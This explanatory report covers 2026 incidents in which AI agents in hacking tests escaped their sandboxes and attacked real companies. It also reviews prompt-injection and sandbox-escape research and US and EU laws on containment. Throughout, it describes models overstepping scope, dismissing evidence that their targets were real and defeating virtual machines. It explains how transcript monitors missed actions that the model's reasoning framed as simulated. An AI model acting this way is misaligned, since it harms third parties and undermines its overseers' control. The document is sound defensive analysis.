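| The model's judgement | Models dismissed signs that targets were real, or assumed they had permission | Models attacked real people, often with invalid reasons for believing they were simulated |

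### Operational failure or model failure

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It had told the models they were offline and instructed them to attack, so the models arguably had reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. They used only basic techniques and never pursued a goal beyond the flag. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

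The evidence on Opus 4.7 largely supports this view. When Anthropic replayed parts of its run, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of trials. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice denying permission, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. It fell to zero when the operator gave a direct instruction. Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed it had permission and hardly ever questioned this, but a clear statement of scope would probably have stopped it.

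Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Anthropic showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the point where the model committed to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model stated that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before. It dropped the original plan only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet.

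These results led Anthropic to revise its July judgement in September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now describes the configuration error as the immediate cause and says the error exposed two alignment failures: biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task.

A comparison between models also suggests that the model is part of the cause. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic thinks one reason is that it left some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure out of Mythos 5's training, a choice it now calls a mistake. The percentages are less reliable than the difference between models, because the automated tester was trying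 to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly thought the exercise was simulated.

Willison (2026) described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies", which reasonably places the responsibility on the operator, since only the operator could have closed the connection. But operational failure explains the agents' behaviour less well in AISI's incident than in Anthropic's. AISI did not tell the agents that they were offline, and 112 of the 122 runs stayed within scope. In some of the others, the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. AISI (2026) accepts both explanations, saying that environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and that alignment failures also contributed.

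The two explanations are compatible. A closed network would have prevented every one of these incidents, so it made sense to fix the networks first. But many useful agents need internet access, and closing a test network doesn't make a model safer in those jobs.

Most of the evidence about the Claude models comes from Anthropic, which made them. AISI's follow-up is a partial check, although the two organisations shared findings as they worked. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR, which investigated the OpenAI incident, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI said in its follow-up that it was also sharing its transcripts with METR.

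### Realistic tests and sealed ones

Testers have good reasons to want the model to have internet access. Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a model tested without that access may appear less dangerous than it is. A developer who relies on that result could release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

Sealed tests can also distort a model's behaviour, because the model may detect that its environment is fake. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment or the people in it were fake. A sealed test might therefore make a model look more reckless than it would be in real use. It can also make a model look safer, if the model behaves well because it suspects that its alignment is being tested. In AISI's follow-up, GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left its results out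 of the replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote this while on the real internet, and some models write it in ordinary use. A tester who discounts such results could dismiss the behaviour that caused these incidents.

Agents can get much of what they need from the internet without an open connection. An operator can install tools in advance, supply packages through a read-only mirror and provide saved copies of reference pages. An open connection mainly adds live services and real people. Those people have not agreed to take part, so a tester cannot reasonably let a model attack them, even if the result would be informative. This weakens the argument that hacking tests need open access to be realistic.

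### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these practices:

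- Run tests in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's own service, keep the access keys outside it, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task has a solution within its scope.
- List the permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a limit even if someone has left the connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes a false statement.
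- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that instructions about scope are useful but can't replace a closed network. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a run might work better than a reminder to a model that is already misbehaving, but the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the instruction would have much longer to lose its effect.

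Monitoring has a similar weakness if it relies on the model's explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Network traffic does not depend on the model's explanations, and unusual traffic alerted AISI.

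Anthropic also built a classifier for its own tests that blocks escape attempts and any unexpected internet use before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests, it found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and better-designed tasks. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has banned internet access entirely. AISI now requires staff to justify it for each test instead of allowing it by default. Anthropic will consider allowing it for outside tests of unreleased models if Anthropic and the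 tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

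## Isolation compared with user approval and model-level defences

Reminding Claude Mythos 5 of its scope made it stop more often in Anthropic's replays, but it still continued in some. Instructions, classifiers and user approval all depend on a model or a person making the right decision each time. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that designers should contain an agent through its environment first and shape the model's behaviour second. Holloran (2026) goes further in *Sandboxing Coding Agents*, claiming that approval prompts and lists of permitted commands will not contain a coding agent, but file and network isolation will if secrets also stay out of the sandbox.

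The case for putting isolation first rests on three assumptions: users approve requests they should refuse, models and classifiers miss some attacks, and a hard limit on access still holds when these other defences fail. All three can be true without isolation being enough. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the model's blast radius too high, so it evidently did not expect isolation to make every model safe to release.

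### What approval prompts catch

Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, as users paid less attention to each prompt the more prompts they saw. Holloran gives the example of a fortieth request in one afternoon to run the same test command. In Anthropic's usage records, users approved about 93% of prompts.

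Most of an agent's requests are presumably harmless and a careful user would approve them, so the 93% approval rate alone is not a measure of fatigue. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them, and one who never read the prompts might approve 100%. It is also unclear from the 93% figure whether the refused requests included the harmful ones. A better test would insert requests known to be harmful and count how many users approved them as the prompts accumulated.

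Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, which let most commands run without a prompt because the kernel already limited what they could do. Prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, not how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented or how carefully users read the remaining prompts. Those prompts probably matter more than the ones that disappeared, since many of them concern a new network destination or a command that needs to run outside the sandbox. If a user carelessly approves such a command, it runs without the sandbox's limits.

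Without a sandbox, a single approval also grants broad permissions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. In the bug-fix example, a developer who approves the project's test script approves everything it does, including any line a stranger recently added. A sandbox limits what the script can do even if nobody has read it.

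Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They let it work and step in when it goes wrong. This may be a better use of their attention than reading many identical approval prompts, but they have to notice the problem in time, and interrupting the agent cannot undo a data leak that has already happened. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

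Some products reduce approval requests by listing commands that need no approval. In March, Willison described an attack on an agent from the data company Snowflake, in which hidden text in a README led the agent to download and run malware. The agent's rules classed the outer command as safe and missed the harmful one nested inside it. Snowflake has fixed this, but Willison distrusts such lists in general. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do, and to limit the process's permissions.

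### How often prompt injections succeed

Anthropic reports that prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt after each failure, they succeeded about 5 to 6% of the time.

If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 100, this gives:

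1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, or 9.5%

Rounding could explain the whole difference between 9.5% and the observed rate. A single-attempt rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1% and produce a success rate of about 5.5% after 100 attempts.

The attempts may also differ in difficulty. Suppose the attacker has a 1.25% chance on each attempt in 8% of the benchmark's scenarios and no chance in the other 92%. The average single-attempt success rate is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in only 8% × (1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰), or about 5.7%, of scenarios. By contrast, an attacker who learns from failures should do better than the formula predicts.

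Repeated attempts raised the success rate about fiftyfold, so the single-attempt rate greatly understates the danger from an attacker who can publish many hostile pages or automate the attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a constant 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would need 693 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Claude Code's auto mode adds a classifier that approves or blocks commands in place of the user. Anthropic reports that it caught about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

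Anthropic later made auto mode the default. In August, Willison reported that Johann Rehberger had found an attack on it that worked 80% of the time with Claude Opus 5, a newer model. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a hostile file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command.

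A reader pointed out to Willison that this was not a conventional prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a hidden instruction. Instead, the attacker changed the environment in which the model ran its own code. A benchmark that counts obeyed instructions would miss such an attack, so the 80% and the 0.1% are compatible. Rehberger also measured a single attack that he had developed until it worked, while the benchmark averages many attacks, and neither figure measures an ordinary user's everyday risk.

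### The pasted prompt

The pasted prompt in Anthropic's February exercise led Claude to send out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 trials (96%). If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 80% to 99.9%. The attack was therefore reliable, but every trial used the same prompt, so the rate cannot be generalized to other deceptive prompts.

The employee had already decided to run the prompt, so checks for departures from the user's instructions had nothing to detect, and an approval step would probably have helped little. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and that only limits on access work in this situation.

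The contractor comparison is generous to the model, since a contractor might well question why a setup step sends passwords to a stranger. A classifier could treat any transfer of credentials as suspicious, whoever requested it, but it would still miss some attacks and sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic's conclusion is sound for any defence that relies on the user's intentions.

This attack would have failed if the sandbox had been unable to read the credentials file or if the network rules had refused the outside address. The file limit is more dependable because a different prompt could have told Claude to send the contents to an attacker's account at an approved service, as the hostile file did in Claude Cowork. Both limits fail if the employee can lift them, since the sender could have used the same email to ask the employee to do so, and an organisation that wants protection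 from pasted prompts therefore has to set them centrally.

### Flaws in the boundary

Anthropic calls an access limit deterministic, meaning that the same request is always allowed or always denied. This consistency also helps an attacker who finds a gap in a sandbox, because the gap works on every attempt until someone repairs it. A model that follows one injection in a thousand will usually not follow the next one.

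More capable models are also better at finding such gaps. The security company Trail of Bits reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had broken out of a virtual machine often enough to leave no doubt that it could. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. The company attributes this to the amount of code the agent can attack, and notes that even running the machine with a display adds exploitable code.

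This weakens Holloran's claim that isolation will contain an agent, at least for the most capable models. It is less damaging to the design of microVMs, which omit most emulated devices, including displays, to reduce the attack surface. But OpenAI's testing agents had escaped from hardened virtual machines by October, so a smaller attack surface does not guarantee containment.

An agent may not need to escape its sandbox to cause a command to run outside it. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) explains research that Pillar Security published in July. The agent wrote a file in its workspace, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran a command because of that file. The sandbox enforced its rules correctly, but the developer's other software treated the agent's output as if the developer had written it. Claude Code's block on writing to Git hooks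 is one defence against this, and another is to change the trusted program so that it does not run such files automatically.

### Harm through permitted access

Tight isolation also makes an agent less useful. Anthropic says the temporary container on claude.ai keeps potential damage to a minimum but limits what Claude can do, because the container has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files. Most work that people want from agents requires more access, and an attacker can misuse whatever access the task requires.

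Cline, a coding assistant, suffered this kind of attack in January. Its developers used an agent to sort issues (bug reports and requests) submitted on GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which cites the security firm grith.ai, anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. An attacker opened one whose title resembled a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package. The resulting supply-chain attack put OpenClaw, an autonomous agent program, on thousands of computers with full system access and without their owners' consent. A sandbox could not have hidden the title from the agent, which had to read titles to sort issues. But sorting issues hardly requires installing software, so narrower access might have prevented the harm.

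The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses a harder case, in which an agent handled gym reservations. Its operator had limited which service the agent could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it may do there. It recommends tying each action to a particular person, operation, resource and condition, and ensuring that agents delegating work pass on less authority than they have.

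These checks are themselves hard limits, enforced outside the model. Part of the disagreement over whether sandboxes suffice is therefore about words. People who call them insufficient often mean a sandbox around code, and propose further limits on what the agent can do through the services it reaches. Such limits still cannot judge the quality of permitted work. The bug-fix example shows which defences help against different failures:

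| What happens | User approval | Model-level defences | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostile page tells the agent to send credentials to an unknown server | Stops it if the developer understands the command and refuses | Usually stop it | Stops it if the credentials are outside the sandbox or the server is not on the allowlist |
| A colleague's pasted prompt contains the same instruction | Unlikely to stop it | Failed in 24 of 25 trials | Stops it under the same conditions |
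| The agent discards uncommitted work to simplify the task | Stops it if the developer notices | Auto mode catches most overeager actions | Stops it only if the agent works on a copy or an overlay |
| The hostile page leads the agent to put a subtle flaw in the fix | Unlikely to stop it, because the edit looks like part of the task | May stop it | Does not stop it |

For the subtle flaw, the developer depends on the model's resistance to the page, on tests and on someone reviewing the code.

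### What isolation hides from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records which programs start, which files they open and which servers they contact, then alerts the security team to anything suspicious. EDR software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's local virtual machine, which had its own kernel.

This loss of visibility grows with the strength of the boundary. A command in Claude Code's process sandbox is still a process on the developer's own system, where endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can observe it. If the command runs in a virtual machine with its own kernel, EDR on the host can observe only the program that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic advises other developers to discuss this with customers early, because some companies' compliance rules require them to monitor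 every machine.

A proxy outside the sandbox can restore some visibility by recording network requests, and unusual traffic alerted the UK AI Security Institute to its incident. But a record of hostnames would have helped little in the Cowork leak, because the stolen files went to Anthropic's own domain, which every session contacts.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called for "contained systems whose behavior we can observe, limits we can test" (quoted in Sabin, 2026, *Forget the sandbox*). A sealed virtual machine without internal monitoring meets only part of that standard.

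### Green's essay and the dispute over the 2026 incidents

Commentators disagreed about what had failed in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quoted in July, blamed the sandboxes. He argued that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable software could have escaped in the same way, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, had expected badly configured sandboxes to be a problem for ordinary users, and suggests that their failure at leading laboratories reflects how those companies think about security.

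In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the views of the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. They report that the AI safety community mostly saw an alignment crisis that would worsen as agents learned to reason covertly.

The evidence supports Ptacek's argument about OpenAI's early failures, since the first message board needed only a shared credential. Later events fit his argument less well. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, and Trail of Bits showed that a recent model could defeat a kind of boundary that many organisations would consider adequate. Better engineering would have prevented much of the harm, but the amount needed depends on what the model can do.

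Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who tries to avoid working on AI, joined this dispute on 30 September as a self-described referee in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He criticises OpenAI for ignoring early signs of the message board and points out that such incidents have continued. The week before he wrote, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot.

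Green describes how a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, could move between AI agents. OpenAI's agents influenced one another through a package cache during training runs, and he imagines personal agents such as Meta's Muse doing so through email, Slack or shared documents. A message could take over one agent and then make it pass the message to the next, which Green calls "the two halves of a worm". Strengthening each agent's virtual machine would not stop the spread, because the message travels through channels that the agents need for their work.

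OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating injections, although Green had seen no case outside a laboratory. One weakness in his comparison is that OpenAI's agents were looking for help with similar tasks and had reason to follow one another's notes. A personal agent sorting someone's email has no such reason, so an attacker would have to overcome its resistance to injection.

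A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of defence combine. Suppose each compromised agent sends the message to k others, and each recipient has a chance p of being taken over. The worm spreads if k × p exceeds 1. At Opus 4.7's single-attempt rate of 0.1%, each agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. If p were 5%, it would have to reach more than 20, which an office mailing list could provide. For a message as effective as Anthropic's pasted prompt, two would be enough. Agents built on the same model would probably share the same weakness, so an average over many attacks could badly underestimate p for the one that spreads.

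Training and classifiers reduce p, while limits on whom an agent may contact reduce k. The operator can set k directly, for example by letting an agent draft messages but requiring a person to send them. Each message then needs a person's approval, which leads to approval fatigue unless the agent sends few enough messages for someone to read each one.

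## Standards, laws and bills that address isolation

Most operators who sandbox an agent, or limit whom it can contact, do so by choice. The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York require developers to secure their models, publish safety plans or report serious incidents, but do not explicitly require them to isolate their agents. Any duty to isolate has to be inferred from those requirements.

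Most of the security duties in these laws and bills are meant to protect a model's weights from people who want to steal or alter them, whereas a sandbox protects other people's systems from the model. The two aims overlap if a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server. But a developer could fully protect its weights and still let an agent break into another company's systems.

The laws also apply mainly to the companies that train the largest models. The developer in the bug-fix example has no duty under them to sandbox the agent. The laws also don't clearly cover outside testers, even though such testers were involved in two of the 2026 incidents. The UK AI Security Institute ran the tests in one, and the company Irregular built the environments in another.

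### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

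These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention isolation, but an agent that attacks outsiders from a test environment could count as a systemic risk that the provider has to reduce. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain whether Article 55 would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It would more clearly have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

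The code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. The code treats a model that might steal its own weights as an insider threat, and lists sandboxes around models among its protections. Of the instruments discussed here, this comes closest to a rule on isolation, but its purpose is to keep the weights from getting out, and signatories can use a different measure that achieves the same goal.

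Signatories also commit to testing their security, including by having people try to break in. They agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it, and to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, presumably including prompt injection. The EU has postponed these rules until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

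### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, call it the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

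The larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain in it how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The law lets developers choose how to manage that risk, though a sandbox is an obvious method. Under this law, the state can enforce isolation, such as running dangerous tests offline, only if the developer has promised it in its framework.

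In February, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 basically requires a developer to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped its sandbox and broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it on that ground. A model deceiving the developer to get around its controls can count without an injury, but only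 if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not require an independent audit. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. According to Hirst and Hossain, the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

California has since passed two laws that could make outside checks more common. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and sets a date of 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law requires a kill switch, a means of shutting a model down quickly. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but Governor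 Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, says Illinois differs mainly in requiring independent audits. An audit is more likely than a published plan to reveal that a sandbox isn't properly isolated, provided the auditor tests the sandbox and doesn't only read the policy.

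### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards but doesn't regulate AI companies. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which invited comments until 9 March.

One of the five groups of questions in NIST's notice concerns the environments where agents act. NIST asked how operators could technically limit an agent's access to its environment, monitor that environment and undo unwanted actions, and whether agents already run widely on the open internet. The notice mentions least privilege as an existing safeguard but does not recommend any particular isolation boundary.

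The risks NIST describes include harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has attacked, such as exploiting a badly specified goal. This resembles what happened at OpenAI six months later. However, NIST excluded comments about people misusing agents for cyberattacks, and most of its questions concern agents in use. It asked how risks differ between internal and external deployment, but asked no separate questions about research tests that run without normal safeguards.

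In February, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected the initiative to cover safeguards against agents gaining extra privileges, ways to give agents their own identities and permissions, and security testing. A related NIST project is exploring how existing login and permission standards could apply to agents. Separate identities would avoid the problems that OpenAI's shared package credential caused.

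NIST has also been drafting sets of controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. These adapt its general catalogue, SP 800-53, which already includes least privilege, process isolation and blocking network traffic by default. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, so an agency that runs a coding agent already has some duty to restrict what that agent can do. NIST's work is voluntary for private companies, though Pillsbury notes that regulators and buyers often expect companies to follow its frameworks.

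*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations that want to use AI agents. Australia's cyber agency led the work, with partners including the US and UK. The guidance warns about prompt injection, which is a reason to limit an agent's access in advance. It creates no legal duties, and none of the six agencies involved checks whether organisations follow it.

The White House also has a voluntary AI security framework. By September, the White House had shared only a high-level description with a few technology companies, according to LaCasse, and advocacy groups were calling for the framework to be published. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the framework covered isolation.

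### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of the federal proposals is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would set three levels of duty for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main additional duties |
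|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Have a licensed outside organisation assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

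The bill does not use the words "sandbox", "isolation" or "containment". The closest it comes is requiring a developer's framework to describe "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights". The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control" of its developer, but only where this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could argue that a poorly isolated test environment falls well short of that threshold.

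Two outside assessors, the annual auditor and the licensed organisation, could still examine isolation. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, and would have little to criticise if the framework left isolation out. The licensed organisation would judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. It would have access to systems and staff, cover internal use and report at least every six months. The government could also order an extra assessment after an incident. The bill does not require assessors to test the sandboxes, though a competent one would probably do so.

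Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. "Loss of control" of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, unlike in California. The bill does not define the phrase, which could greatly affect when a developer has to report. OpenAI staff noticed agents' forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to report that access within 72 hours if it counted as loss of control, but if the phrase applied only once agents had attacked another company, the report would have come too late to prevent the attack.

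Members of the public could also report incidents, so a company under attack from someone else's agents could alert the government without waiting for the developer to notice.

The bill would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

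An order could depend on whether the developer had "specified safeguards or security measures" in place, so the Secretary could presumably let research continue only in a sandbox that met stated conditions. This would be the bill's most direct way to require isolation, but the Secretary could use it only in an emergency.

Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wants to add explicit containment guidelines to the FRONTIER Act. At an event after the Hugging Face attack, he said the bill "assumed" that developers and outside organisations would do a lot on containment. He was looking for advice on how to write the guidelines. He gave no draft wording, so it is unclear whether he would require particular technical measures or only a result, such as no unapproved internet access.

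A Commerce Department official might also be able to add such a rule without his amendment. The bill would require the official to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The official would have to cover the listed topics but could apparently go further, for example by requiring developers to explain how they isolate tests.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act

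Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and models trained with at least $100 million of computing power, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*.

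These developers would have to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Grounds for intervention would include a model pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, hiding abilities from its monitors, resisting shutdown, killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. A developer without a kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day.

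Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* adds that developers would have to report incidents and preserve forensic records. Those records could help investigators work out how an agent escaped its sandbox. Neither account of the bill mentions a requirement to use a sandbox.

The bill exempts red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, if they are run under controlled conditions. The scope of the exemption would depend largely on what "controlled" means. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all believed that the environments for their hacking tests were adequately controlled. If a developer's belief were enough, the exemption could cover the kind of incident that prompted the bill, but it would end when an agent escaped if the environment actually had to contain the model.

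A kill switch also relies partly on isolation, because a developer can shut down the copies of a model that run on its own machines, but not a copy of the weights that has reached someone else's server. Shutting down a model also does not undo changes its agents have already made, such as the key material that OpenAI's agents stored in the package cache.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that it would give NIST a year to publish standards for organisations to deploy AI agents securely. The standards would cover checking what agents do, evaluating their security, and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter and an up-to-date inventory of every agent.

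The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal civilian agencies would apply them in their security programmes, and the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. NIST could include sandboxing in the standards, but the topics Axios lists mainly concern finding and tracing an organisation's agents. With an inventory, a company could see that a coding agent was running on a developer's laptop, but the inventory would not limit what that agent could read.

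Axios also describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet agent vendors and assess their security practices.

### How the proposals fit together and where they stand

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would conflict if Congress passed both as described. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could provide a different way only if it expressly referred to that section of the FRONTIER Act. If the AI Kill Switch Act lacked that reference, a developer could challenge a shutdown order from the Homeland Security Secretary.

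The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The ban would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although lawyers might dispute which existing duties count as "new". States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

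None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that left committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to introduce them again. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Before the election, LaCasse reported that House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and that Lieu was helping to lead the effort. Some Democrats on existing committees might resist it because they would lose influence.

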